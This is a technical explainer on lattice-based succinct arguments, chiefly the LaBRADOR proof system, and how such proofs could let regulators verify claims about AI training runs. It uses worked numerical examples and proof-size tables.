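# Lattice-based polynomial commitments and succinct arguments for verifying AI training

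## What these proofs are and what they could show about AI training

A succinct argument is a cryptographic proof that a computation gave the claimed result. The proof is far smaller than the computation, and nobody with realistic computing power can forge one for a false claim. A party called the prover makes the proof, and another called the verifier checks it. If the prover can send the whole proof in one message, with no questions from the verifier, cryptographers call it a SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge). Some succinct arguments are also zero-knowledge, meaning they reveal nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

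AI developers make many claims about the data, procedure and computing power used in their training runs, and outsiders mostly have to take their word for it. The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models above a training threshold of about 10^25 arithmetic operations, and enforcement rests on developers' own reports, as Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. A succinct argument could let a regulator check some of these reports without seeing the weights or the data.

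Such a proof may have to stay convincing for decades, so its resistance to quantum computers matters. A large quantum computer would break proofs built on elliptic curves. Proofs built only on hash functions should survive but tend to be big. A third family uses lattices, the mathematics behind much of the new quantum-resistant encryption. In *LaBRADOR*, Beullens and Seiler (2023) list security against quantum computers and smaller proofs than hash-based ones among their reasons for working on lattice-based proofs.

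### The statement to prove

Suppose that before training starts a developer publishes two commitments, one to a dataset D and one to the initial weights w₀. A commitment is a short value that fixes a longer piece of data, so that the developer cannot later produce different data to match it. After training, the developer publishes a third commitment, to the final weights w_T. The training program Train is public and settles everything else: architecture, loss, optimiser, batch order, number of steps, random seed. The statement is then

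*I know D, w₀ and w_T that match the three commitments, and w_T = Train(D, w₀).*

The witness is the data the prover must know for this to hold. Here it consists of the dataset, the weights and every intermediate value of the training run.

Cryptographers call a zero-knowledge proof of this statement a proof of training. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), which presents the Kaizen system, defines it in nearly these terms, and *ZKBoost* (2026) uses the same definition for XGBoost, a method that trains decision trees. Most existing protocols, as described in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025), start from the data and a random seed and prove every iteration up to the final model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes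 proofs of training from verifiable testing, which proves that a reported score is the committed model's score on the declared test set, and from verifiable inference, which proves that an answer came from the committed model.

If a proof of training is valid, the developer cannot have added extra data, run more steps than declared or swapped the final weights for others. Further proofs can also build on it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes ZkAudit, a system in which the developer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Auditors can later ask for the value of any function of those weights and data, with a proof that the value is right. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that each step's proof include a running total of arithmetic operations, which must stay below a bound the developer committed to at the start.

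The statement does not cover where D came from. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) assumes that the dataset is authentic, notes that earlier work on proofs of training does too, and excludes forged datasets from its threat model. This is a large assumption for governance, because a developer who commits to poisoned or mislabelled data and trains on it faithfully will still produce a valid proof. The proof also does not cover a second run that the developer never committed to, on machines nobody knows about. If the developer may choose the seed after looking at results, it can train fifty times and prove only the run it likes.

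Proving how well a finished model performs takes less computation than proving how it was trained. In *zkLLMPoT*, by Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor picks test sequences, and the developer proves what loss the model attains on them. Because the developer commits before seeing the test, it cannot tune the weights to it. For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proving the operations they benchmarked took 41 to 59 seconds, and proving time does not depend on how long training lasted. They put Kaizen at about 15 minutes for a single training iteration of VGG-11, a small image network. Despite its name, *zkLLMPoT* is what Peng and colleagues call verifiable testing. It cannot settle a question about training data or compute, because a good score on the auditor's test is compatible with any training history.

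Proof systems also use different arithmetic from the hardware that trains the model. They calculate with whole numbers modulo a prime, where the order of additions never matters, whereas graphics processors use floating-point numbers, where rounding can make it matter. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, while adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by proving statements about a copy of the model rounded to integers. That is tolerable for a test score, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that it is inadequate for training, where the proof must show that particular operations took place. They propose encoding the rounding rules themselves, at roughly 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition, and checking only a random sample of entries to limit the work. With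 4,605 samples, an auditor has about a 10^-20 chance of missing an error that affects 1% of entries. A single such check would miss an error in one entry out of ten thousand about 63% of the time, so sampling proves something weaker than the statement above.

### From a training run to one random question

The standard method has four steps: write the computation as equations, turn the equations into polynomials, commit to the polynomials, and answer questions about their values at random points.

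For the equations, a common format is R1CS (rank-one constraint system). Each equation says that one linear combination of the variables times another equals a third. Take a model with a single weight w that predicts w·x for the input x, where the right answer is y. One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with learning rate 1, becomes three equations:

- w · x = p
- (p − y) · x = g
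- (w − g) · 1 = w′

With w = 3, x = 2 and y = 4, the prediction p is 6, the gradient g is 4 and the new weight w′ is −1. A real training step consists largely of an enormous number of equations like these. Functions such as the exponential do not fit this format well, so the prover usually shows that each of their input-output pairs appears in a public table. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) calls this a lookup argument.

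Next come the polynomials. Put the numbers 3, 2, 4 and 7 in a table at the positions (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The polynomial

f(x, y) = 3 + x − y + 4xy

takes exactly these values there, and no other polynomial does so with each variable at most to the first power. A polynomial of this restricted kind is multilinear. A table with 2^n entries needs n variables, so a billion weights fit into a multilinear polynomial in 30 variables.

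This lets the verifier check one random point instead of the whole table, using the sum-check protocol of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. Suppose the prover claims that the four values of f add up to 16. It sends the polynomial 5 + 6x, which is f summed over the two choices of y. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 11, add up to 16. It then picks a random x, say 10, where the polynomial equals 65. The prover sends f(10, y) = 13 + 39y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 13 and 52, which add up to 65 as required. The verifier picks a random y, say 3, where this new polynomial equals 130. The only remaining check is whether f(10, 3) equals 130, and it does.

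If the prover had claimed 17, it would have needed a different first polynomial. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so unless the verifier happens to pick that point, the next round also starts from a false claim, which eventually becomes a false claim about f(10, 3). Real systems work modulo a large prime or in a similar finite field, so the verifier picks from a huge range. With 40 rounds of polynomials of degree 3, in a field of 2^128 elements, a cheating prover succeeds with probability below 2^-121.

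Many useful claims can be written as sums. If the errors in the equations of an R1CS, each multiplied by a random weight, add up to zero, then all the equations hold, apart from a tiny chance that nonzero errors cancel out. Each entry of a matrix product is also a sum, and Liang and colleagues use sum-check to prove a language model's matrix products directly, without R1CS. *Sum-check Is All You Need* (Thaler, 2025) argues that the fastest provers are those that rely on sum-check most, because a prover spends its time committing to data and proving the data well-formed, and sum-check reduces both. But an introduction published by ZKProof (2020) notes that the proofs grow at least with the logarithm of the computation's size, and that sum-check alone is not zero-knowledge.

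A polynomial commitment lets the verifier learn f(10, 3) without reading the whole table. The prover commits to f at the start, before it knows any of the random points, and at the end it proves what f equals at the point the verifier arrived at. Fenzi explains in a talk on lattice-based commitments that the polynomial protocol around the commitment is secure even against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power, and that only the commitment relies on cryptography. So one can largely replace the cryptographic foundation of a proof system by replacing the commitment. The security firm zkSecurity describes Greyhound, a lattice-based polynomial commitment with proofs of about 50 KB, as "essentially plug-and-play" with proof systems of this design.

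The Fiat–Shamir transform removes the need for the prover and verifier to interact. The prover computes each random challenge itself by hashing all the messages so far. It cannot control the challenge, because any change to a message changes the hash unpredictably. Anyone can then check the finished proof by recomputing the hashes. Scaramuzza and colleagues note that security proofs for this step usually treat the hash function as an ideal random function, which is called the random oracle model.

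### Soundness, and why knowledge matters

A proof system has k bits of soundness if a cheater succeeds with probability of about 2^-k per attempt. After the Fiat–Shamir transform, a cheater can generate challenges privately, discard the bad ones and publish only a proof that happens to pass. Forty bits might be enough for an interactive proof, where a failed attempt exposes the cheater, but a published proof needs far more, and designers usually aim for about 128.

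Plain soundness means only that the prover cannot prove false statements, which is almost worthless for training. Because commitments compress data, there are vastly more datasets than commitments. For any three published commitments, there almost certainly exist data D and weights w₀ and w_T that match them and satisfy the training equation, although nobody could find them. The statement "there exist D, w₀ and w_T such that..." is therefore almost certainly true whatever the developer did.

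Knowledge soundness closes this gap. Beullens and Seiler define it through an extractor, an algorithm that may run the prover, rewind it and ask it different questions. If a prover convinces the verifier with probability ε, the extractor must output a valid witness with probability at least ε − κ, where κ is a tiny soundness error. The extractor's existence is a mathematical fact about the protocol, and nobody runs it on a real developer. It shows that anyone who can answer the verifier's questions must have the data, because the data can be recovered from their answers over several runs. Liang and colleagues' audit needs knowledge soundness. They list only plain soundness among the properties they require, though they describe their proof as one that the prover knows a witness.

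### Elliptic curves, hashes and lattices

Polynomial commitments in or near practical use rest on one of three foundations. Lugstein, who built a teaching implementation of a lattice-based system called Lantern, notes that most zero-knowledge systems today use elliptic curves. Their commitments are secure only if the discrete logarithm problem is hard: given points P and Q = kP on a curve, find the number k. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves this problem. It uses the function that sends a pair of numbers (a, b) to the point aP + bQ, which repeats because raising a by k and lowering b by 1 leaves the result unchanged. A quantum computer can evaluate the function on a superposition of all pairs and find k from the repeating pattern. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the length of k, so larger curves would delay the attack only slightly. Someone who knows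 k can open one commitment to two different polynomials and so prove false statements.

Hash functions have no such pattern to find. Quantum computers speed up brute-force search against them, but slightly longer hashes make up for that. Hash-based proofs are large because of this same lack of structure. A verifier that has the hashes of two vectors learns nothing about the hash of their sum, so it cannot merge many claims into one by adding commitments and has to look at many individual entries instead.

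Lattice commitments occupy a middle ground because they can be added and no known quantum algorithm breaks them efficiently. They require a stronger assumption than hash-based proofs do, because algebraic structure gives attackers more to work with. Beullens and Seiler remark that for years lattice systems produced larger proofs than hash-based ones despite the stronger assumption. LaBRADOR was the first lattice system to produce smaller proofs, at 58 KB for about a million R1CS constraints.

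### Short vectors

The underlying problem is easy to state. Take a random matrix A with n rows and many more columns, m, whose entries are integers modulo q. Find a vector x of integers, not all zero, such that

A·x = 0 (mod q) and ‖x‖ ≤ β.

Here ‖x‖ is the norm, or ordinary length, of the vector x, and β is a fixed bound. This is the short integer solution problem, or SIS. Without the bound, it could be solved with routine linear algebra.

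The Ajtai commitment uses the same matrix. To commit to a short vector s, the prover publishes t = A·s (mod q). Anyone who finds two different short vectors s and s′ with the same commitment has solved SIS, because A·(s − s′) = 0 (mod q) and s − s′ has at most twice the permitted norm. The commitment therefore binds the prover to one short vector as long as SIS is hard for the doubled bound.

A toy case shows both the mechanism and the ways it fails. Let q = 97 and let A be the single row (5, 17, 42, 60). Four different vectors commit to the value 5:

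| Vector s | A·s before reduction | A·s mod 97 | Norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 102 | 5 | 1.41 |
| (0, 6, 0, 0) | 102 | 5 | 6 |
| (2, −6, 0, 0) | −92 | 5 | 6.32 |

The first two vectors are both short. Their difference, (1, 0, −1, −1), gives 5 − 42 − 60 = −97, which is 0 modulo 97. This is a short solution, so the commitment is not secure. Such a collision should be expected, because the 16 vectors of zeros and ones form 120 pairs, and each pair has about a 1 in 97 chance of giving the same result modulo 97.

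In the dimensions used in practice, collisions are far more plentiful, yet nobody can find them. A message of a million bits has 2^1,000,000 possible values, while its commitment may be only a few thousand bits long, so on average an enormous number of messages must share each commitment. Even the best form of guessing would need around 2^1024 attempts to find a collision for a 2,048-bit commitment. Serious attackers instead use lattice reduction, a family of algorithms that gradually shorten long solutions. Designers choose n, q and β so that these algorithms stall well before they reach the bound.

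The last two rows of the table show why the prover has to prove that its vector is short. Those vectors can be found without a search, because (m, 6 − 6m, 0, 0) commits to 5 for any first entry m. A developer not held to a norm bound could therefore publish the value 5, wait to see what the auditor asks, and then open the commitment with whatever first entry suits its answer. The same attack works in any dimension. Hash-based and curve-based commitments don't require a proof of shortness, and this requirement accounts for much of the complexity of lattice proofs. According to zkSecurity's *Playing with LaBRADOR*, most lattice-based proof systems include some check on norms for this reason.

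Practical systems replace the integers in A with polynomials. They work in the ring Z_q[X]/(X^d + 1), whose elements are polynomials of degree below d with coefficients modulo q, multiplied as usual except that X^d equals −1. With d = 4, for example, X³ times X² is X⁵, which becomes −X. SIS over this ring is called Module-SIS, and LaBRADOR relies on the assumption that it is hard, with d = 64 and q close to 2^32. Each ring element holds 64 coefficients, or 2,048 bits, and multiplying by it is equivalent to multiplying by a 64-by-64 matrix, which would otherwise take 4,096 numbers to write down. Fast multiplication methods also apply. The drawback is that security depends on the added assumption that the regular pattern inside these matrices does not help an attacker.

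Two properties make the Ajtai commitment attractive for something as large as a training run. First, its size depends on the security level and hardly at all on the length of the message, so a commitment to a billion weights can be almost as short as one to a thousand. Second, its setup is transparent, because A is random and anyone can regenerate it by hashing a public phrase. Some curve-based systems need parameters made from a secret number that must then be destroyed, since anyone who keeps it can forge proofs. Rival states in a treaty would find it hard to agree on who should be trusted to destroy it. Secrecy for the developer takes extra work. As arnaucube (2026) points out in *Notes on Labrador, a lattice-based SNARK scheme*, the plain commitment is binding but not hiding, and the developer has to append a small random vector to conceal the message. LaBRADOR is not zero-knowledge either,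 and Beullens and Seiler leave that to an additional layer that masks the witness first.

### Making any vector short

Training data and intermediate values are not usually short vectors, but writing each number in digits makes them short. Modulo 97, the number 75 is a large entry. In binary it is 1 + 2 + 8 + 64, which gives the digits (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1), lowest first, and a vector of norm 2. Every number below 97 fits in seven binary digits, so the norm is never above √7, or about 2.65.

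Multiplying the digits by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 and adding the results recovers the original number, and this operation is linear. Nguyen's *Towards Fast Verification* writes it as a "gadget matrix" G, with one row of powers of two for every entry of the original vector. Because G is linear, any linear equation in the original numbers becomes a linear equation in their digits, so the prover can work with the digits from then on.

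Binary digits make the vector log₂ q times as long, rounded up, which is seven times for q = 97 and 32 times for a modulus near 2^32. The number of columns in the matrix A grows by the same factor, so the prover has more to multiply. A larger base needs fewer digits. LaBRADOR uses digits centred on zero, so that in base 4 they run from −2 to 2, and 75 becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1), since −1 − 4 + 16 + 64 = 75. This takes four digits instead of seven, but their worst-case norm is 4, compared with 2.65 for seven binary digits. A looser norm bound makes SIS easier to solve, so the designer has to compensate with a larger commitment.

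Neural networks are a fairly favourable case because weights rounded to 8 bits are already tiny next to a modulus of 2^32 and need little or no splitting into digits, though the sums inside a large matrix product do grow. Commitments are harder to handle because the output of A·s looks like random numbers modulo q and is therefore far from short. A prover committing to a list of commitments must first split each one into digits.

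## LaBRADOR: short proofs by recursion

For years, the size of practical lattice-based proofs grew in proportion to the witness, though the size for a given witness fell quickly. In a 2023 talk, Beullens and Seiler showed that the best proof of one small reference statement shrank from 3.8 MB in 2017 to 14 KB in 2022. But a witness a thousand times larger would still have needed about 14 MB. In 2022, Seiler and Ngoc Khanh Nguyen published the first reasonably practical lattice system with sublinear proofs, which grow more slowly than the witness. LaBRADOR followed at the CRYPTO conference in 2023. Its proofs are more than a hundred times smaller than that system's, and the best later lattice systems have used its techniques.

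LaBRADOR's short proofs come from recursion. A round of the protocol ends with the verifier checking that a vector of small norm satisfies some equations. At first this vector has far too many entries to send, so the prover runs the protocol again to prove that it knows such a vector. Each round adds about 4 KB to the proof and leaves a vector with fewer entries, and after six or seven rounds the prover can send the vector itself.

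This only works if the equations at the end of a round have the same form as those at the start. Beullens and Seiler call this form the principal relation.

### The principal relation

The witness consists of r vectors s₁, …, s_r, each with n entries from the polynomial ring. They must satisfy a list of equations of the form

Σ aᵢⱼ⟨sᵢ, sⱼ⟩ + Σ ⟨φᵢ, sᵢ⟩ = b

and one norm bound for all of them together:

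‖s₁‖² + … + ‖s_r‖² ≤ β².

Here ⟨s, t⟩ is the dot product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. Each equation has its own public ring elements aᵢⱼ and b and its own public vectors φᵢ.

Both sides of such an equation are polynomials with 64 coefficients. For some equations, the relation requires only the constant coefficients to agree. These weaker equations can express conditions on individual numbers, which ring multiplication would otherwise mix together. For example, the dot product of (1, 2) and (3, 4) is 1·3 + 2·4 = 11, but 11 is not a coefficient of (1 + 2X)(3 + 4X) = 3 + 10X + 8X². Replacing X by 1/X in the left factor gives (1 + 2X⁻¹)(3 + 4X) = 11 + 4X + 6X⁻¹, whose constant coefficient is 11.

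### Translating R1CS

Beullens and Seiler give two translations from R1CS into this form, one for bits and one for large numbers.

In the binary version, every variable is 0 or 1 and each equation has the form a·b = c, where a, b and c are sums of variables modulo 2. The prover commits to the variables and to all the values of a, b and c, and must first show that these are all bits. For any integer x, the product x(x − 1) is never negative, and it is zero only when x is 0 or 1. The prover can therefore show that every committed value is a bit by proving that these products add up to zero, which takes a single equation. The proof checks this sum only modulo q, but the norm bound keeps the sum too small to wrap around.

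The same method works for the multiplications, because for bits a, b and c, a·b = c holds exactly when a + b − 2c is also a bit. To check that a, b and c are the right sums of variables, the verifier checks random combinations of those sums. Each combination misses an error with probability one half, so using 128 of them reduces that probability to 2^-128.

The arithmetic version works modulo 2^64 + 1. In the ring, X^64 = −1, and 2^64 also equals −1 modulo 2^64 + 1, so the prover can store a number as a polynomial whose value at X = 2 is that number. For example, 7 becomes X³ − 1 and 3 becomes X² − 1. Their product is X⁵ − X³ − X² + 1, which at X = 2 gives 32 − 8 − 4 + 1 = 21. The coefficients of a stored number are only −1, 0 and 1, so the vectors are short from the start. Because 2^64 + 1 is not prime and its smallest factor is 274,177, a random check could miss an error about once in 274,177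 tries, so the prover has to repeat it eight times.

Beullens and Seiler recommend the arithmetic version for additions and multiplications, and the binary version for comparisons, range checks and small lookup tables. A training step needs both versions, and one proof can combine them.

Both translations eventually need a larger modulus q as the computation grows, because q must exceed sums that run over the whole witness. With q near 2^32 and as many variables as equations, the paper's conditions allow about 126 million binary equations but only about 1.7 million arithmetic ones.

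### Committing twice

At the start of a round, the prover uses the same matrix A to make an Ajtai commitment tᵢ = A·sᵢ, called an inner commitment, to each of the r vectors. According to the talk by Beullens and Seiler, each inner commitment takes about 4 KB. A large statement starts with 112 vectors, so sending all the inner commitments would take about 450 KB.

The prover therefore commits to the inner commitments tᵢ. It splits them into digits, concatenates the digits into one vector t and sends only the outer commitment u₁ = B·t, where B is another public random matrix. The inner commitments join the witness for the next round, where the protocol compresses them along with everything else.

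### Proving shortness by projection

The verifier still needs to check that the sᵢ are short. It picks a random matrix Π with 256 rows and one column for each coefficient in the witness. Each entry is 0 with probability 1/2, and 1 or −1 with probability 1/4 each. The prover puts all the witness's coefficients into one vector s and sends the 256 numbers p = Π·s.

Each of these numbers is the sum of about half the coefficients of s, chosen at random and given random signs. Its square is ‖s‖²/2 on average, so the 256 squares add up to about 128‖s‖². The norm of p is therefore about √128, or 11.3, times the norm of s, so the verifier can estimate the length of a vector with millions of entries from 256 numbers. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is the general result that random projections into a few dimensions roughly preserve length.

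The verifier accepts if ‖p‖ ≤ √128·β. An honest prover with a witness of norm β passes about half the time, and otherwise asks for a new matrix. A cheater with a longer witness needs an unusually short projection. The chance that ‖p‖ falls below √30·‖s‖ is only about 2^-128, so the verifier can conclude that

‖s‖ ≤ √(128/30)·β ≈ 2.07β.

The prover shows only that p is correct modulo q, so the projection of a vector with a very large norm could wrap around and look small. LaBRADOR adapts its projection test from Gentry, Halevi and Lyubashevsky, who had ruled this out only for norm bounds far below q, with a required gap that grew with the vector's dimension. Their 256-bit modulus was large enough to allow this gap. Beullens and Seiler proved that a bound of q/125 is enough for vectors of any dimension, which makes the test usable with 32-bit numbers.

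The prover also has to show that it computed p correctly. Each entry of p is a dot product of the witness with a public row of Π, so this just adds 256 equations to the list.

### Combining the equations

By now there may be millions of equations. The verifier picks random weights, and both sides add up the weighted equations.

The protocol first combines the equations that concern only constant coefficients, using random numbers modulo q as weights. Errors in false equations could cancel out in one such combination with probability about 2^-32, so the protocol makes four separate combinations, which reduces the probability to about 2^-128. The prover then sends the other 63 coefficients of each combination, which turns all four into full ring equations. Finally, both sides merge these four with all the other full equations, using random ring elements as weights. The ring is so large that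 errors cancel with probability at most about 2^-1024, so one combination is enough.

### Opening everything at once

What remains is a single equation about r vectors that the verifier has not seen. The verifier sends a short random polynomial cᵢ for each vector, called a challenge, and the prover answers with

z = c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + c_r s_r.

Beullens and Seiler call this an amortised opening because the prover opens r commitments with a single vector, z. The verifier checks that A·z = c₁t₁ + … + c_r t_r, where t₁, …, t_r are the inner commitments, and that z is short.

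The verifier still needs the dot products of the original vectors to check whether the equation holds for them. The prover computes gᵢⱼ = ⟨sᵢ, sⱼ⟩ for every pair and commits to these values before it sees the challenges. Beullens and Seiler call them garbage polynomials.

An example with ordinary integers shows how they help. Let s₁ = (1, 2) and s₂ = (3, −1), and suppose the equation is ⟨s₁, s₂⟩ = 1. The prover commits to g₁₁ = 5, g₁₂ = 1 and g₂₂ = 10. If the challenges are 2 and 1, then z = (5, 3) and ⟨z, z⟩ = 34. The committed values should give the same result, and they do:

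2²·5 + 2·(2·1)·1 + 1²·10 = 34.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that ⟨s₁, s₂⟩ = 0. It can hide the change by raising g₁₁ to 6, because 4·6 + 0 + 10 is also 34. But this works only for some challenges. With challenges 1 and 1, z is (4, 1) and ⟨z, z⟩ is 17, while the false values give 16. The real protocol draws each challenge from a set of more than 2^128 polynomials, so a false value passes with probability at most about 2^-127.

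The protocol handles the linear terms ⟨φᵢ, sᵢ⟩ the same way, using garbage polynomials hᵢⱼ. The hᵢⱼ depend on the random weights from the previous step, so the prover commits to them later, in a second outer commitment u₂. The gᵢⱼ don't depend on any challenge, so they can go into u₁. arnaucube points out that the LaBRADOR paper's main text puts the gᵢⱼ into u₂, while its protocol diagram puts them into u₁, which allows a slightly better security proof.

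Once the garbage polynomials are known to be correct, the original equation becomes Σ aᵢⱼgᵢⱼ + Σ hᵢᵢ = b, which no longer contains the sᵢ.

### Why the witness shrinks

The prover could now send z, the inner commitments and the garbage polynomials for the verifier to check directly. Each check would be a dot-product equation or a norm bound, so the checks together form a new instance of the principal relation, with these values as its witness. Instead of checking the values directly, the prover and verifier merge the norm bounds into one and start the next round on this new instance.

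Before the next round, the prover makes two adjustments. The coefficients of z are larger than those of the original vectors, by a factor of about 90 when there are 112 vectors, so the prover splits z into two digits, z = z₀ + b·z₁, for a suitable base b. Amortisation needs many vectors to combine, so the prover also cuts z₀, z₁ and the rest of the new witness into shorter pieces, which become the s₁, s₂, … of the next round.

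The number of pieces involves a trade-off. If the witness has N entries in r pieces, then z has only N/r entries, but there are roughly r² garbage polynomials. The two balance when r is about N^(1/3), and then about N^(2/3) entries remain. A witness of a billion entries would shrink to about a million, then to ten thousand, then to a few hundred, apart from constant factors. Those factors matter a lot in practice, as the figures of Beullens and Seiler for 2^25 binary equations show:

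| Round | Vectors | Entries per vector | Witness (KB) | Added to the proof (KB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 112 | 37,450 | 32,768 | 3.98 |
| 2 | 33 | 4,780 | 5,107 | 3.99 |
| 3 | 15 | 1,231 | 713 | 3.52 |
| 4 | 8 | 616 | 196 | 3.37 |
| 5 | 7 | 326 | 85 | 3.34 |
| 6 | 5 | 326 | 56 | 4.22 |
| 7 | 4 | 163 | 41 | 30.91 |

The translation from R1CS adds 0.5 KB, for a total of 53.84 KB. It also makes the witness eight times larger than the original variables, which take up 4,096 KB, because the prover also needs the vectors for a, b and c, and a copy of all four vectors with X replaced by 1/X.

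In rounds 1 to 6, the prover sends two outer commitments, the 256 projected numbers and the four completed polynomials. The challenges take almost no space because both sides can expand them from 128-bit seeds. The last round accounts for more than half of the proof because the prover sends the remaining witness in full. In that round, the prover omits the outer commitments, which would be pointless. It also receives the challenges one at a time, which lets it merge most of the garbage polynomials.

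A larger statement mostly affects the early rounds, which add little to the proof's size. Reducing the number of equations 32-fold, from 2^25 to 2^20, still leaves a proof of 49 KB.

### Weak openings and slack

To recover the witness, as knowledge soundness requires, LaBRADOR's extractor runs the prover until it has two accepted answers, z and z′, to challenges that differ only in the one for sᵢ. Let δ = cᵢ − cᵢ′ be the difference between these two challenges. When the extractor subtracts the two answers, all the other vectors cancel, and it can compute

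s* = (z − z′)/δ, which satisfies A·s* = tᵢ.

The vector s* satisfies the inner commitment equation, but it may not be short enough to be a valid opening, since dividing by a short polynomial usually gives large coefficients. Extraction guarantees only that δ·s* = z − z′ is short.

Beullens and Seiler therefore use weak openings. A weak opening of norm γ for a commitment t is a vector s together with a difference δ of two challenges, such that A·s = t and ‖δ·s‖ ≤ γ. The vector s itself can have any norm.

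Weak openings still bind the prover. Suppose someone finds two of them for the same t, (s, δ) and (s′, δ′), with s ≠ s′. Set

x = δδ′(s − s′).

Then A·x = δδ′(t − t) = 0. The vector x is not zero, because the differences of distinct challenges are invertible. To bound its norm, write it as

x = δ′(δ·s) − δ(δ′·s′).

Multiplying a vector by a challenge increases its norm by a factor of at most T, so multiplying it by a difference of two challenges increases its norm by a factor of at most 2T. Each of the two terms therefore has norm at most 2Tγ, and ‖x‖ ≤ 4Tγ. So x solves Module-SIS for the bound 4Tγ, which is assumed to be infeasible.

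In LaBRADOR, T = 15, so Module-SIS must be hard for a bound of 60γ, whereas ordinary openings would require only 2γ. This is why the inner commitments are large. The outer commitments need only the factor of 2, so they can be much smaller.

To keep T low, each challenge has 23 coefficients equal to 0, 31 equal to ±1 and 10 equal to ±2, and the verifier discards any challenge that could lengthen a vector by a factor of more than 15. On average, it draws about six challenges for each one it keeps. Whether the differences between challenges are invertible depends on the ring, and zkSecurity found three implementations whose choice of modulus or ring broke the security argument.

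The extractor now has a vector s* for each inner commitment, but the projection test is still needed to show that these vectors are short. The outer commitment u₁ fixed the inner commitments, and through them the s*, before the verifier picked Π. The test therefore applies to the s*, and their combined norm is at most 2.07β.

An honest prover needs a witness of norm at most β, but the extractor is only guaranteed to find one of norm at most 2.07β. This gap, called the slack, doesn't weaken an R1CS proof, because the translations keep the sums below q even at norm 2.07β, so values that should be bits are exactly bits.

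Slack becomes a problem when a proof must establish an exact bound on length. Falcon, a quantum-resistant signature scheme, accepts a signature only if its vectors are shorter than a fixed bound. As Nevado, Kim and Stopar explain in *Lattice-based signature aggregation*, the projection is too imprecise to prove this, and it covers the whole witness instead of each signature separately. *Aggregating Falcon Signatures with LaBRADOR* (2024) solves this with Lagrange's theorem that every non-negative integer is a sum of four squares. To show that ‖s‖² ≤ β², the prover supplies four integers whose squares add up to β² − ‖s‖². Proving that each rounding error in a training step stays within half a unit would also require exact equations, such as a range check in binary R1CS.

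The slack does not build up from round to round. Each round tests the norm of its own witness afresh, so the factor for the original witness stays at 2.07. In earlier lattice adaptations of Bulletproofs, a recursive proof system for elliptic curves, the guaranteed norm of the extracted vector grew by a factor of 12d³ with every level of recursion (about three million for d = 64), so designers had to choose a very large modulus.

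Beullens and Seiler prove a soundness error of 2^-125 for one round, and the errors add up over rounds, so seven rounds give about 2^-122. Their proof covers the interactive protocol. Security is harder to prove after the Fiat–Shamir transform, because a cheating prover can retry at every stage of a long protocol. *Aggregating Falcon Signatures with LaBRADOR* gave the first complete analysis of knowledge soundness for the non-interactive version.

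### Proof sizes in 2023

Beullens and Seiler calculated proof sizes for d = 64 and q near 2^32, with commitments large enough for an estimated 128 bits of security. They compared the arithmetic version of LaBRADOR with four hash-based systems. All sizes are in kilobytes:

| Equations | LaBRADOR | Aurora | Shockwave | Ligero | Brakedown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2^10 | 47 | 235 | 72 | 135 | 1,279 |
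| 2^15 | 52 | 461 | 284 | 721 | 3,165 |
| 2^20 | 58 | 831 | 1,384 | 4,905 | 10,230 |

LaBRADOR's advantage over Shockwave is modest for small statements. For a million equations, its proof is 14 times smaller than that of Aurora, the best of the four at that size. The gap should keep widening, because LaBRADOR's proofs grow with the logarithm of the number of equations, while Aurora's grow with the square of that logarithm.

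The comparison is somewhat uneven. The Shockwave and Brakedown figures come from a paper that used 256-bit numbers, whereas Aurora and Ligero ran with 64-bit numbers. Aurora's proofs also get considerably smaller if one accepts some unproven assumptions about its security, though Beullens and Seiler state that LaBRADOR's are still smaller. *A Toolkit for Succinct Lattice-Based Zero Knowledge Proofs* (Biasioli, Bolboceanu and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs of this type as the smallest of any post-quantum system, at under 100 KB for statements of any size. Seiler is a co-author, so this is partly an assessment of his own work.

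The sizes in the table exclude the extra layer that hides the witness. Without that layer, the last message reveals combinations of the witness. Biasioli and colleagues built the first concrete version of LaBRADOR with such a layer, using the 2022 proof system that had produced a 14 KB proof for the small reference statement.

### The verifier's work

LaBRADOR's proofs are short, but verifying one takes work proportional to the size of the statement. To form the weighted sum of all the equations, the verifier has to multiply every coefficient of every equation by a random weight. It cannot do this in advance because the weights depend on the prover's commitments.

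A training run repeats the same kind of step many times, so its equations might have a compact description that lets the verifier add them up with a shortcut. That shortcut would not cover the projection matrix Π, whose rows the verifier also has to combine. Π is random and has 256 entries for every coefficient of the witness. In the example with 2^25 binary equations, the witness has 2^28 coefficients, so Π has 2^36 entries, or about 69 billion. The verifier has to generate every entry from a seed and use it, although nobody has to send or store them.

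The first round takes up almost all of the verifier's time, because in later rounds the number of equations does not depend on the size of the original statement and the witnesses shrink quickly.

The 2023 paper contains no timings, but Seiler later helped to write an implementation in C. Nevado and colleagues used a modified version of it to prove that they had large batches of valid Falcon signatures, on one core of a laptop processor:

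| Signatures | Proving | Verifying | Proof size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 1.69 s | 0.77 s | 78 KB |
| 6,000 | 3.79 s | 1.68 s | 72 KB |
| 10,000 | 5.96 s | 2.65 s | 74 KB |

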